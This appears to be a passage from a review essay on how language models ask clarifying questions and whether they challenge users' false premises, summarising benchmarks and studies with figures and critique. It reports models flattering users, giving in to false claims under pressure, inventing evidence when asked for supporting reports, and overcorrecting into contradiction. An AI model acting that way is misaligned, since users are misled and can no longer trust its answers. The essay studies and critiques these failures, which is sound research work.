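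The test may understate the harm, because the simulated user had worded its messages to fit the original replies. "Yes, 20 an hour" is harder to follow without the question before it. Averages can also obscure the effect of individual replies. Li, Li and colleagues picked 237 conversations that had gone clearly worse than the full prompt and blanked one reply at a time. In 64% of them, at least one of these changes improved the result, though most individual changes made no difference. With about six attempts per conversation, some would have improved by chance, so 64% overestimates how often a single reply caused the worse result. But on a subset with one model, blanking a reply still helped more than rerunning the conversation unchanged.

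A few bad replies probably do serious damage, and the rest are harmless. In the sprint conversation, the first draft of the plan is an obvious candidate for a damaging reply. An assistant that learns about the approvals afterwards might add a line about contacting legal earlier and leave the weekly sprints in place. It would probably do better to set the draft aside, restate everything the manager has said and write a new plan from that.

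Longer coding jobs show a similar drop with a somewhat different cause. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 75 programming tasks, either with complete requirements or through a simulated developer who started vaguely and added requirements while reviewing the code. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 51% of the tasks with complete requirements and 27% with the developer, and GPT-5.5 fell from 48% to 25%. When GPT-5.5 labelled the reasons for 287 failures, about a third of the labels were for forgotten requirements and another third for ordinary coding mistakes. Only 14% were for misunderstandings or bad assumptions. Another 12% were for requirements that the simulated developer never mentioned, which is a fault in the simulation.

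Slow disclosure explains only a small part of that drop. When the simulated user gave most of the requirements early, each model still solved only 29% of the tasks, compared with 23% and 25% for the slower user under the same simulator. Each figure comes from a single run of 75 tasks, so the difference between the two users could be due to chance.

### Finding out what to ask

In all of these experiments, the user eventually supplies the facts whether or not the model asks, so the experiments measure how well models use information but not how well they elicit it. Huang and colleagues' problem set, MT-InfoSeek, tests elicitation by removing facts from the problems and revealing them only when the model asks.

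Each problem has a number k, the smallest number of missing facts that would determine the answer, whatever those facts turned out to be. In Huang and colleagues' example, an animal can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers would always identify it, so k is 3.

In the batch task, the model must request every fact it might need before it sees any of them. In the sequential task, it requests one fact at a time and judges after each answer whether it knows enough to give its solution. If the first answer is that the animal has gills, it must be the shark, and the other two questions are unnecessary.

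Models did poorly on the batch task. They underestimated how many facts were missing from the logic puzzles and struggled to identify them. No model identified exactly the right facts more than 40% of the time when two were missing, or more than 20% when three were. Telling models how many facts were missing helped only modestly, so better estimates of that number would not be enough.

A poor first question mattered less in the sequential task. An assistant that began by asking about sprint calendars could still recover if it kept asking. Huang and colleagues compared conversations in which the first question was useful with those in which the first was not but the second was. For 12 of 14 models, the two groups ended with sufficient information at rates within five percentage points of each other. When three facts were missing, the quality of a model's first few questions no longer predicted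 how often it got everything it needed, but the quality of its later questions did.

The two tasks have different scoring rules, so these results alone can't show that sequential questions are better. The earlier comparison with equal numbers of requests is fairer, and it often favoured spreading them over turns.

### How late is too late

A question can also come at the wrong time. Asking what a report is for is much more useful before the assistant has written it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tried to measure how quickly the answer to a clarifying question loses value as an agent works.

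The 84 task variants came from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas contains short jobs with software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro involves repairing code. Each variant had something missing, which could be the goal, an input such as the location of the data, a constraint such as a date range, or background knowledge. The models tested were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on MCP-Atlas only, DeepSeek V3.2.

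Each variant had seven conditions. In one, the model had the detail from the start, and in another it never got it. In the other five, a message from the user supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the model normally needed with complete instructions. A typical message was "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." With three attempts per condition, this came to just over 6,000 runs. The model couldn't ask questions, so the experiment measures how much an answer helps at each point, not whether models would ask for it.

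Gulati and colleagues expected the value to fall as the agent commits itself to work that depends on the missing detail. They express this as an upper bound:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) · (1 − C(t))

VoI(0) is the detail's value at the start, VoI(t) is its value at time t, and C(t) is the share of work already committed by then. On MCP-Atlas, knowing the goal from the start raised success from 0.40 to 0.80, so VoI(0) was 0.40. If half the work is committed by the midpoint, learning the goal then can add at most 0.20, raising success to no more than 0.60.

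Gulati and colleagues define C as the share of the actions taken so far that depend on the missing detail. If an agent has taken one action and it depended on the goal, C is already 1 and the bound implies that learning the goal is worthless, which is clearly wrong. The bound makes more sense if C is the share of the whole job that the agent can no longer redo. A draft sprint plan would then add almost nothing to C, while a company-wide announcement of weekly sprints would add quite a lot.

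The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The percentages show when the detail arrived.

| Missing detail and benchmark | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
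| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, supplying a missing goal after 10% of the work helped nearly as much as having it from the start, but supplying it halfway through hardly helped. This is the paper's most striking result, but it comes from only 18 combinations of task and model, of which 14 succeeded at the first point (0.78) and 9 at the second (0.50). In code repair, a goal supplied at 90% still gave a success rate of 0.71, against 0.46 with no goal. Office tasks showed no clear effect of when the goal was supplied, mostly because the models failed nearly all of them regardless of what information they had.

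The abstract also says that any kind of clarification in the second half of the work leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The results don't support this. When a constraint arrived 90% of the way through a code repair, the agent scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 without it, and the body of the paper acknowledges that late constraints did no harm there. The agent also did better with every other late detail on SWE-Bench Pro than with none. The strongest evidence of harm is from late input on MCP-Atlas, where the agent scored 0.25 with it and 0.33 without, a difference of about two cases out of 28.

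SWE-Bench Pro may make late answers look more useful than they are, though. Some of its tasks needed only one action, so the message arrived after that action in all five conditions, and "90%" was no later than the others. Answers usually help more when they arrive earlier, but a late answer is usually better than none. How quickly their value declines seems to depend on how easily the agent can redo its work.

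Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide whether to ask questions, in 100 office sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, although it was told that critical information might be missing and that it should use the question tool. The paper concludes that no model asks at the best time. That is plausible, but the evidence for a narrow early window for asking comes from MCP-Atlas, and on these office tasks providing the goal early helped no more than providing it late. I find it more worrying that the models often didn't ask at all.

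### Asking before the work starts

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on current models. Its 100 tasks are built from real software jobs that each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. A coding model starts with an incomplete request and can question a simulated client without limit. It then builds the software without further help, and passes only if the result meets every acceptance test.

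GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the nine models, at 67%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 60%. The lowest score was 39%. Li, Wang and colleagues also ran two of the cheaper models under other conditions that separate the effects of asking, timing and complete information.

| What the model could learn from the client | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 5% |
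| Answers to questions, asked at any time during coding | 26% | 13% |
| Answers to questions, asked before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions helped both models enormously, but they still did far worse than they would have with complete requirements. One reason is that they stopped too soon. Excluding unusually long or short conversations, the nine models fully uncovered only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements on average. The models that *ReqElicitGym* tested on websites had the same problem. Models usually understood the requirements they did uncover. When Li, Wang and colleagues quizzed them on requirements that the client had fully explained, 3% to 6% of their answers were wrong.

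The two middle rows are the closest thing here to a direct test of pacing. Models did much worse when they could ask questions at any time than when they had to finish asking before they started coding, even though the first setup gave them more freedom. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 30 tasks succeeded only when the questions came first, and 7 only when the model could mix questions with coding. For GLM-5.3 Flash the numbers were 29 and 3. Both models also gave worse answers about the requirements after mixing questions with coding, which suggests that they understood what the client wanted less well. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that models confuse old assumptions with new information when questions and coding alternate, much as they do under staged disclosure.

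A simpler explanation is that a separate question phase makes models ask more. The instructions for that phase told the model to check what it had to deliver, what inputs and outputs the client expected and how the client would judge the result. A model that can start coding immediately may do so without asking questions. Li, Wang and colleagues don't report the number of questions in each format, so the timing of the questions may matter less than having a phase set aside for them and a reminder of what to ask. Either explanation supports giving an assistant a phase for questions before the work begins.

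The instructions for that phase discouraged a long opening questionnaire and favored one decision per message, but allowed closely related questions together, so the phase fell between a batch and a strict sequence. The result supports staged elicitation over asking along the way, but doesn't show how many questions to put in each message.

### A limit on the number of questions

A client who has commissioned a $4,000 project will probably tolerate more questions than someone returning a pair of shoes. Zhang and colleagues found in customer service tests that a simple cap on questions saved more effort than a value-of-information rule. They also measured what models lose under different caps.

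Limiting models to one question reduced the paper's measure of the demand on users' attention by 73%, a limit of two by 52% and a limit of three by 36%. Task reward fell from 49.4 by 7.1, 4.0 and 2.8 points respectively. The paper's summary reports that models kept 86% to 94% of their reward, a favourable figure because it includes the 35 or so points a model would have earned without asking anything. Of the reward that questions added, models kept only 49% with a limit of one, 71% with a limit of two and 80% with a limit of three.

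The models behind those averages differ widely in how well they ask questions. On telephone and internet support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and scored 5.5 points higher than when it asked none, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. Across all the customer service tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than twice as much per unit of user attention as any of the other six models. A tight limit on questions therefore makes the most sense for a model that asks bad ones. With user attention valued at about three points of reward per unit, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the rest with one.

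Asking more questions also doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the user's important needs. In the shopping tasks, the simulated customer withheld about seven requirements on average, and models with no limit uncovered only 31% of them. Zhang and colleagues had the model check each question against a record of the user's earlier answers before asking it. This removed many pointless questions, but in the shopping tasks it also blocked some useful ones, because the model mistook options on a product page for choices the customer had already made. An assistant could make the same mistake with the manager, treating weekly sprints as settled because the request mentions them.

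### What simulated users leave out

Researchers write a simulated user's requirements first and then hide some of them from the assistant, so the user already has an answer to every good question. Real clients often work out what they want because somebody asks, and sometimes they get it wrong. *SWE-Clar* removed even the simulated client's accidental mistakes by having a second model review its replies, which led the client to correct about 260 wrong ones before the coding model saw them.

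Simulated users also answer every question and never leave. Laban and colleagues point out that their simulated conversations always end with enough information to solve the task, and they expect real ones to go worse. That may be true for staged disclosure, but elicitation could be either easier or harder with real users. The students in Korn and colleagues' chatbot interviews sometimes volunteered more than they were asked for, while a busy customer may ignore the question.

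A result can reverse depending on how forthcoming the simulated user is. When Zhang and colleagues limited GPT-6 Astra to one question, reviewing that question before it was asked raised reward by 11.7 points with simulated users who revealed only what the model asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points with the benchmarks' original simulated users. Nobody knows which kind of simulated user is closer to real customers.

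Simulated users don't get tired either. Zhang and colleagues partly made up for this by having two people read pairs of conversations and judge which would be more tiring. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the readers chose the one with the higher score on the attention measure as more tiring 75% of the time. But reading a transcript isn't the same as answering the questions, and none of the simulated customers could give up halfway.

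This matters particularly for the choice between batch and sequential questions. In the earlier calculation, a sequence was better only if the burden of an extra turn, t, was small enough compared with the burden of a question. For a simulated user t is zero, so a sequence never does worse than a batch. A simulation can show how much more information a sequence brings out, but unless the researchers add a penalty for turns, it can't show whether a person would sit through it.

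These users also don't believe anything false. As in the earlier tests of unreliable users, the assistant succeeds by delivering what they want, so it would lose marks if it talked a simulated manager out of weekly sprints.

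## Tests of whether models challenge a false premise

Other tests measure challenging directly by putting a false or doubtful claim in the user's message and checking whether the model objects. They measure almost no eliciting, because the model has nothing to find out from the user.

### The same false claim in five wordings

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, 2026) collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They put each claim into five requests that take it for granted with increasing strength. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile, the neutral request asks the model to verify it, and the strongest tells the model to compile a comprehensive report confirming the claim.

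Models that reason before answering failed to dispute 26% to 42% of the false claims, averaged over the five wordings, including the neutral request, which presupposes nothing. With the strongest wording, they failed to dispute 37% to 70%. The table gives the share of false claims that three of these models disputed.

| The user's request | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
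| Asks whether the claim is true | 84% | 79% | 79% |
| Has heard the claim and asks for more | 79% | 71% | 69% |
| Treats the claim as accepted and asks for evidence | 76% | 67% | 63% |
| Asks for an article supporting it | 70% | 61% | 50% |
| Demands a report confirming it | 59% | 63% | 30% |

The first row is a rough measure of what each model knows. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16% of the false claims in that row and 41% when the user demanded a report, so the wording accounted for about 25 percentage points of its failures. For GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, the wording accounted for 49 points. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

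The manager's request for a sprint plan is closer to the bottom rows than to the top one, because the manager asks for a document and never asks whether the idea is sound. But in the bottom rows the user both sounds surer and sets a different task, and a report "confirming" something leaves little room to dispute it. The test can't show which change matters more.

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points, but it sometimes also made models doubt more true claims. With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B disputed 67% of false claims, up from 55%, but accepted only 70% of true claims, down from 77%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both true and false claims.

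Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies in which two models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty while reasoning but usually reached a confident conclusion anyway. About 12% contained invented evidence, nearly always when the user had asked for an article or a report.

### Knowing a fact without using it

A model may accept a false claim because it lacks the correct information. To test this, Lachenmaier and colleagues asked about each political fact in two ways. They asked directly whether a party favours a policy, or whether it opposes it. They also asked a loaded question that presupposed the wrong answer, such as whether voters had discovered that the party favours something it opposes.

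GPT-4o answered 76.5% of the direct questions correctly but rejected the false presupposition in only 38.1% of its replies to loaded questions. It went along with the presupposition in 41.4%, and the rest were too vague to classify. The 76.5% and 38.1% figures aren't directly comparable, because guessing yes or no would get half the direct questions right.

A fairer comparison uses only the facts that GPT-4o clearly knew. The model answered six direct questions about each fact, three in each direction. Where all six answers were right, it rejected the false presupposition in all three of its replies to a loaded question only 53% of the time. Where at most one was right, it accepted the presupposition in all three replies 85% of the time. Knowing the fact helped a lot but didn't reliably lead to a correction. An assistant that has learned about the approvals could fail in the same way.

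GPT-4o also tended to agree when questions presupposed nothing. It correctly answered 89.5% of direct questions when the answer was yes, but 63.6% when the answer was no. Lachenmaier and colleagues connect this to the way people avoid contradicting each other, though a general tendency to answer yes would produce the same pattern. The smaller Llama model scored 51.4% on direct questions, no better than guessing, so its low rejection rate of 20.7% may mostly reflect a lack of knowledge.

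The study didn't analyse loaded questions with true presuppositions, so it can't show how often these models would challenge a true one. The models are also from 2024.

### Turning a claim into a question

In *Ask Don't Tell*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, looked for features of the user's message that make models sycophantic (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or criticism.

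They started with 40 yes-or-no questions on which reasonable people could disagree, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. The topics were hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. A model then turned each question into ten claims. Two were plain statements, one for yes and one for no. In the other eight, "I" or "the user" believed the claim or was convinced of it, again with versions for yes and no. With the original question, that made 11 wordings of each question and 440 prompts.

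GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every prompt ten times, using 150 to 200 words per answer. Two models then graded each answer from 0 to 3 on five behaviours, such as flattery and avoiding disagreement, for a total between 0 and 15.

Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Dubois and colleagues report that answers to claims scored 24 percentage points higher. If that means 24% of the scale, the gap would be 3.6 points, which is hard to reconcile with a median score of 1, so it may be smaller than it sounds. Among the claims, plain statements drew the least sycophancy. "I believe" drew much more, and "I am convinced" only slightly more than that. Claims about what "I" think drew somewhat more than claims about what "the user" thinks.

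Some of the gap between questions and claims may come from the grading. Two of the five graded behaviours are excessive agreement and matching the user's preferences, and a neutral question gives the model no opinion to agree with.

The second experiment avoids most of this problem because every user starts with a claim. In one version, the model restated the claim as a question and then answered it. In another, a separate model did the rewriting and passed on only the question. In a third, the model was told not to be sycophantic. A control version had similar instructions but left the claim unchanged.

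| What the system did with the user's claim | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Answered it as it stood | 1.13 |
| Answered with an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Restated it as a question, then answered | 0.16 |
| Had another model rewrite it, then answered only the question | −0.55 |

Only the differences between these estimates are meaningful in the statistical model that produced them. The instruction cut the odds of a higher sycophancy score by a factor of about 1.9, restating the claim by 2.6, and the separate rewriting step by 5.4. The separate step probably worked best because the answering model's input didn't include what the user believed. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped only slightly, less than the plain instruction did.

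The user wrote each question, or a model rewrote the user's claim as one. Nobody asked the user anything, so the results aren't evidence about clarifying questions. The 40 topics also have no right answers, so the experiment measures how readily models side with the user and can't show whether they correct errors.

Restating the claim as a question might still help the manager. An assistant that turns "weekly sprints will make us ship faster" into "Will weekly sprints make us ship faster?" has a reason to consider what else could slow a release. But the manager asked for a plan, so someone has to find the claim inside the request first. Mechanically rewriting the request as "Could you write a plan for weekly sprints?" would leave the assumption unquestioned.

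Loaded questions are also a problem. The prompt in the experiment told models to repeat a question unchanged, so "How do we fix the delay that our long sprints cause?" would be repeated with its premise intact. The political prompts that misled GPT-4o were also already phrased as questions. Phrasing a claim as a question seems to help only if the question leaves the claim open.

### Telling a model not to be sycophantic

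The plain instruction did less than rewriting in *Ask Don't Tell*, but it still helped. In Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, a similar instruction sometimes made things worse. They measure how far a model's answers follow a hint from the user that contains no evidence:

S = log₁₀ [P(yes | hint towards yes) ÷ P(yes | hint towards no)]

If a model answers yes to 80% of questions when the user adds "It is certainly the case" and to 20% when the user adds "It is certainly not the case", S is log₁₀ 4, or about 0.6. A model that ignores the hints scores 0, and one that tends to answer against them has a negative score. Calculating S requires neither an answer key nor a second model as a judge.

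Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on moral disputes, contested debate questions and choices between two written answers. Hints generally had larger effects when they expressed more certainty, and commands such as "Consider that it's certainly A" had the largest. When Llama 4 Scout chose between answers, the score for commands rose from 0.28 with tentative wording to 1.83 with wording that expressed certainty. A score of 1.83 means that Llama picked answer A about 68 times as often when the hint favoured it. Hints phrased as questions barely affected Llama's choices on this task, which fits the findings of *Ask Don't Tell*.

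On the debate questions, Bhalla and Gligorić then told the models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence the answer. Some models followed the user's hints less after this, but Llama followed them even more. Claude Haiku 4.5 became more likely to contradict the user, whatever the user had suggested. Bhalla and Gligorić report in their results that Claude Opus 4.6 partly improved, but say in their discussion that it over-corrected. The instruction had the least effect when the user sounded certain, which was also when the models were most sycophantic.

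A longer prompt with ten worked examples was more effective. Each example identified the user's hint, considered the answer under the opposite hint, and answered from general knowledge before deciding. Llama's score fell from 0.56 to 0.06 for hints expressed with the most certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 over-corrected even more, reaching −0.37, so it said yes less than half as often when the user hinted at yes. In a separate check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence when using this method.

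The longer prompt's worked examples let the models write out several steps before answering, while the plain instruction required a single word. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having room to think rather than from the prompt's content. A single word also rules out qualified answers such as "yes, but only if releases don't have to wait for approval", which are often the best replies to a doubtful premise. The models in *Ask Don't Tell* had at least 150 words, which could be why the plain instruction worked better there.

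### "Right?" and "maybe?"

Both studies suggest that models agree more with users who sound sure. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found the reverse in one case. Parikh asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or whether to rent or buy a home, and allowed only yes-or-no answers. Each decision had two reasonable options, and Parikh asked about both so that a model's own preference between them cancelled out.

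Some questions were neutral, while others stated the choice and added "right?" or "maybe?", as in "Luna is the better choice, right?" Parikh repeated the comparison with three versions of the neutral question, adjusting the tagged sentences to match. The table shows the models' average rate of "yes" answers.

| Neutral version | Neutral | With "right?" | With "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
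| The same question, naming both options first | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Nearly every model agreed more often after "maybe?" than after "right?", by 21 to 30 points on average. This may be partly because a model can truthfully say of each of two names that it is maybe the better one. The gap was smallest, but still present, in the last row, where that reading is less natural.

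Newer models resisted the tag "right?" more than older ones did. Compared with the first neutral version, the tag raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo but lowered it by 28 points in GPT-6.1 Sol. It raised agreement by 7 points in Claude 3 Haiku and lowered it by 39 points in Claude Sonnet 5.5.

This apparent progress did not hold when the user stated the same preference in a different way. With "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models, including those that resisted the tag most. The newer models therefore seem to react to the form of the sentence rather than to a general suspicion that the user wants approval. Parikh warns that a test with one fixed phrase could make a model appear to have stopped giving in to users' preferences when it still does so with other phrasing.

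The size of the tag's effect also depends on which neutral question it is compared with. "Right?" lowered agreement by 17 points compared with "Should I go with Luna?", but by only about 1 point compared with a neutral question that named both options. Every test that subtracts a neutral condition has this weakness, including the comparison between questions and claims in *Ask Don't Tell*. Since Parikh's decisions have no wrong answers, a model that says no to "right?" isn't correcting an error. A manager who writes "I've settled on weekly sprints" may get less resistance than one who writes "weekly sprints are better, right?", even if both are equally mistaken.

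### Before and after the model has answered

The experiments so far stop after one reply. In a longer conversation, the user can also object to what the model has said. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, compared presenting a false medical claim in the user's first message with presenting it in reply to a correct answer. They used 500 medical questions and five open models, and varied the user's stated profession and the evidence for the claim. They ran every combination ten times, for a total of 1.2 million trials.

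Models gave in to the false claim in 2.53% of trials when it came in the first message and in 6.99% when it came as an objection to the model's answer. The real difference may be slightly larger, because Ping and colleagues counted objections only when the model's first answer was correct, whereas the first-message trials included questions the model might have got wrong anyway.

Invented evidence had opposite effects in the two positions.

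| The user's support for the false claim | In the first message | After a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99% | 8.69% |
| One invented article | 2.53% | 6.63% |
| Invented guidelines and expert consensus | 3.08% | 5.67% |

A model that receives the claim and the evidence together has to answer the question and check the source at the same time. If the source comes after the model has answered, the model can focus on checking it. The written reasoning of two models supports this explanation. They spent 24% of their sentences on the user's claim and evidence when the false source came second, compared with 18% when it came first.

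The pattern has exceptions. After Qwen2.5 72B had answered correctly, one invented article raised the rate at which it gave in from 7.91% to 12.55%. In Qwen3 235B, invented evidence slightly lowered the rate even in the first message. An objection with the best invented evidence still succeeded more often on average than a first message with the same evidence, so these results don't show that fake sources make a model safe.

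Models that spent more than 40% of the sentences in their reasoning reconsidering their previous answer gave in to objections about 77% of the time. Self-doubt might lead models to give in, or models already on the way to giving in might write more about their mistakes, and Ping and colleagues don't claim to know which.

Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions reduced the rate from 3.73% to 1.34% for claims in the first message, but only from 7.80% to 6.30% for objections. As with GPT-4o and the German parties, some of these models had the correct fact available but didn't use it.

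The choice of questions mattered more than the choice of model. Models gave in on 16.6% of trials about how common a disease is or who is at risk of it, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for other kinds of question. The same model could therefore rank very differently on two tests that ask about different things. Ping and colleagues also note that SycEval, an earlier study using the same medical collection, found more sycophancy when the false claim came first, so it is too early to say that objections are always more dangerous than false claims made at the start.

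### Five replies to a persistent user

In Ping and colleagues' experiment, "multi-turn" means a single objection. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conversations, in which a simulated user sent five messages and the model replied to each. The user followed a plan to seek praise, repeat a request or press for agreement, and adapted to the model's replies. In one example, a user worried about a performance review wants help justifying altered test data. Another model judged the whole conversation.

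With an ordinary prompt, the eight models failed between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the 390 sycophancy scenarios. GPT-6 Astra failed 27% and Claude Fable 5.1 failed 49%. In 94% of the failures that the researchers could locate, the sentence the judge quoted came after the first reply.

| Reply | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of located failures | 6% | 17% | 20% | 26% | 31% |

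If failures were equally likely in every reply, the first would contain 20% of them. But the judge quoted the clearest failure, not necessarily the earliest, so some problems may have started sooner than the table suggests. Some failures also can't occur in the first reply. The most common one was abandoning a well-supported position under pressure, which requires the model to have taken a position in an earlier reply.

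A single-turn test would therefore miss most of what *FIGS* measures, but this doesn't show that long conversations by themselves make models less likely to challenge a false premise. The simulated user's plan adds pressure as the conversation goes on, so the fifth reply follows both more turns and more pressure.

Average failure rates barely rose with the severity of the scenario. There were three levels, ranging from a calm user who had little at stake and accepted correction to an insistent user who faced serious consequences. From lowest to highest, the rates were 46.5%, 46.7% and 48.6%. Pressure might matter less than expected, or models might be more careful when the stakes are high, which would hide the effect of pressure. The researchers had also picked the harder of two versions of each scenario, which could have evened out the levels.

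Pulipaka and colleagues also tried a detailed prompt that put accuracy first. Unlike the short instruction in *SWAY*, it reduced sycophancy in every model, from 64% to 7% in Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27% to 3% in GPT-6 Astra. But it also made replies colder. On a separate set of 110 scenarios testing whether models acknowledged what users had shared, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Coldness could undermine a correction if users react to it the way counselling clients react to confrontation, though *FIGS* didn't test whether anyone changed their mind.

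A third prompt asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth. It cut Gemini's sycophancy failures to 25% and its failures to acknowledge the user to 1%. The researchers wrote the prompt to do well on their own scoring rules, so the result shows that models can combine firmness and warmth, but not how well the prompt would work elsewhere.

### Length without pressure

The best way to isolate the effect of conversation length is to give a model a long conversation in which nobody pushes for anything. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) did this in one part of *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, a study with real users. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot their ordinary questions, averaging 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without this history.

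The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. Without any history, 30% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 73% from GPT-4.1 Mini were sycophantic, and the other three models fell in between.

To test the effect of length alone, Jain and colleagues replaced each student's history with unrelated conversations of the same total length. These contained no information about the student and no pressure to agree. Sycophancy still rose by about 15 percentage points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Llama result needs some caution because the model produced nonsense with 55% of these histories, and the researchers had to exclude those cases. A model close to producing nonsense may give worse advice for reasons that have little to do with agreeing.

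Real conversation histories raised sycophancy by about 25 points in Llama, 12 in Gemini, 4 in GPT-4.1 Mini and 2 in Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Length alone can therefore make some models more agreeable, but the effect was small or absent in others.

The evidence that objections change answers is stronger, since Ping and colleagues found a clear difference after a single objection. But no experiment here varies length and pressure separately within the same conversations. A direct test would place the same objection after one turn or ten, with the intervening turns either neutral or insistent.

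Asking questions one at a time makes the conversation longer, but a manager who is answering questions about where finished work waits isn't pressing the assistant to agree. The high failure rates in *FIGS* are therefore a better guide to what might happen after the assistant has challenged the sprint plan and the manager has objected three times. They don't show that sequential questions make an assistant give in.

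### What models assume about the user

Models also seem to adjust their answers to who they think is asking. In Ping and colleagues' tests, the odds that a model would drop a correct answer were 2.62 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as for a layperson. The odds were 2.19 times as high for a medical student, but only 1.23 times as high for a nurse. Giving more weight to a physician is reasonable when the model is unsure, but much less so when its instructions contain the verified answer. It is also hard to see why a student should get more deference than a nurse.

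Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that a model may assume from a strongly worded request that the user wants agreement, and treat agreement as the goal. Parikh's results don't fit the simplest version of this idea. "Right?" and "I've settled on it" both reveal what the user hopes to hear, but many newer models resisted the first and went along with the second.

Jain and colleagues condensed each student's history into a short profile, similar to the memory features of commercial chatbots. The profiles raised sycophancy by about 45 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT-4.1 Mini, far more than the full histories did. Sycophancy didn't change significantly in Llama or GPT-5.1. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have had as much influence as the information about the student.

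A second task gives better evidence that models use what they infer. The students rated how closely short explanations of political topics matched their own views. Having a history made no significant difference overall. But when a model had correctly inferred a student's politics, the student rated its explanations about a quarter to half a point closer to their own views on a four-point scale.

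This could be a problem for an assistant that is good at eliciting, because the more it learns about the manager's goals, worries and commitments, the more it can tailor its answers to what the manager would like to hear. An assistant that knows about the approvals can correct the plan, but if it also knows that the manager promised weekly sprints to the board, it might soften the correction until it no longer sounds like a correction. None of these studies tests this directly, because none has a model question a user and then measures whether the model challenges them. Still, the risk is a good reason to elicit facts about the releases before asking how attached the manager is to the plan.

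### Corrections that readers can find

Nearly all of these tests measure whether a reply contains a challenge, but the challenge may be unclear. Lachenmaier and colleagues classed 48% of Llama's replies to loaded questions as imprecise, meaning a reader couldn't tell whether the model accepted the false claim. They also counted a reply as a rejection even if it only implied the party's real position. A voter reading quickly might miss an implied correction, even though a linguist looking for it would find it.

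*FIGS* has a separate rule against burying the point. A reply breaks it if, for example, it opens by calling a draft good and leaves the serious objection among minor edits. With the ordinary and accuracy-first prompts, the judge cited this rule in about 12% of the located failures, compared with about 65% for giving way to pressure. Burying the point was therefore less common than giving way, at least among failures that a judge can spot.

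*Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) is about corrections that are too unclear to change what readers believe. A model that gives such a correction can pass a test that checks for disagreement and still leave the user as misinformed as before. A stricter test would measure what people believe after reading the reply.

Suppose a manager blames slow releases on long sprints and asks for a plan to switch to weekly ones, but releases wait three weeks for approval. If the assistant writes four pages on weekly sprints and adds near the end that "approval times may also affect delivery", a judge checking for a challenge might count that sentence. The manager would probably still blame the sprints. The manager would be much more likely to notice the problem before the plan goes out to the team if the first sentence mentioned the three-week wait and said that shorter sprints won't reduce it.

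## Experiments with people who answer an assistant's questions

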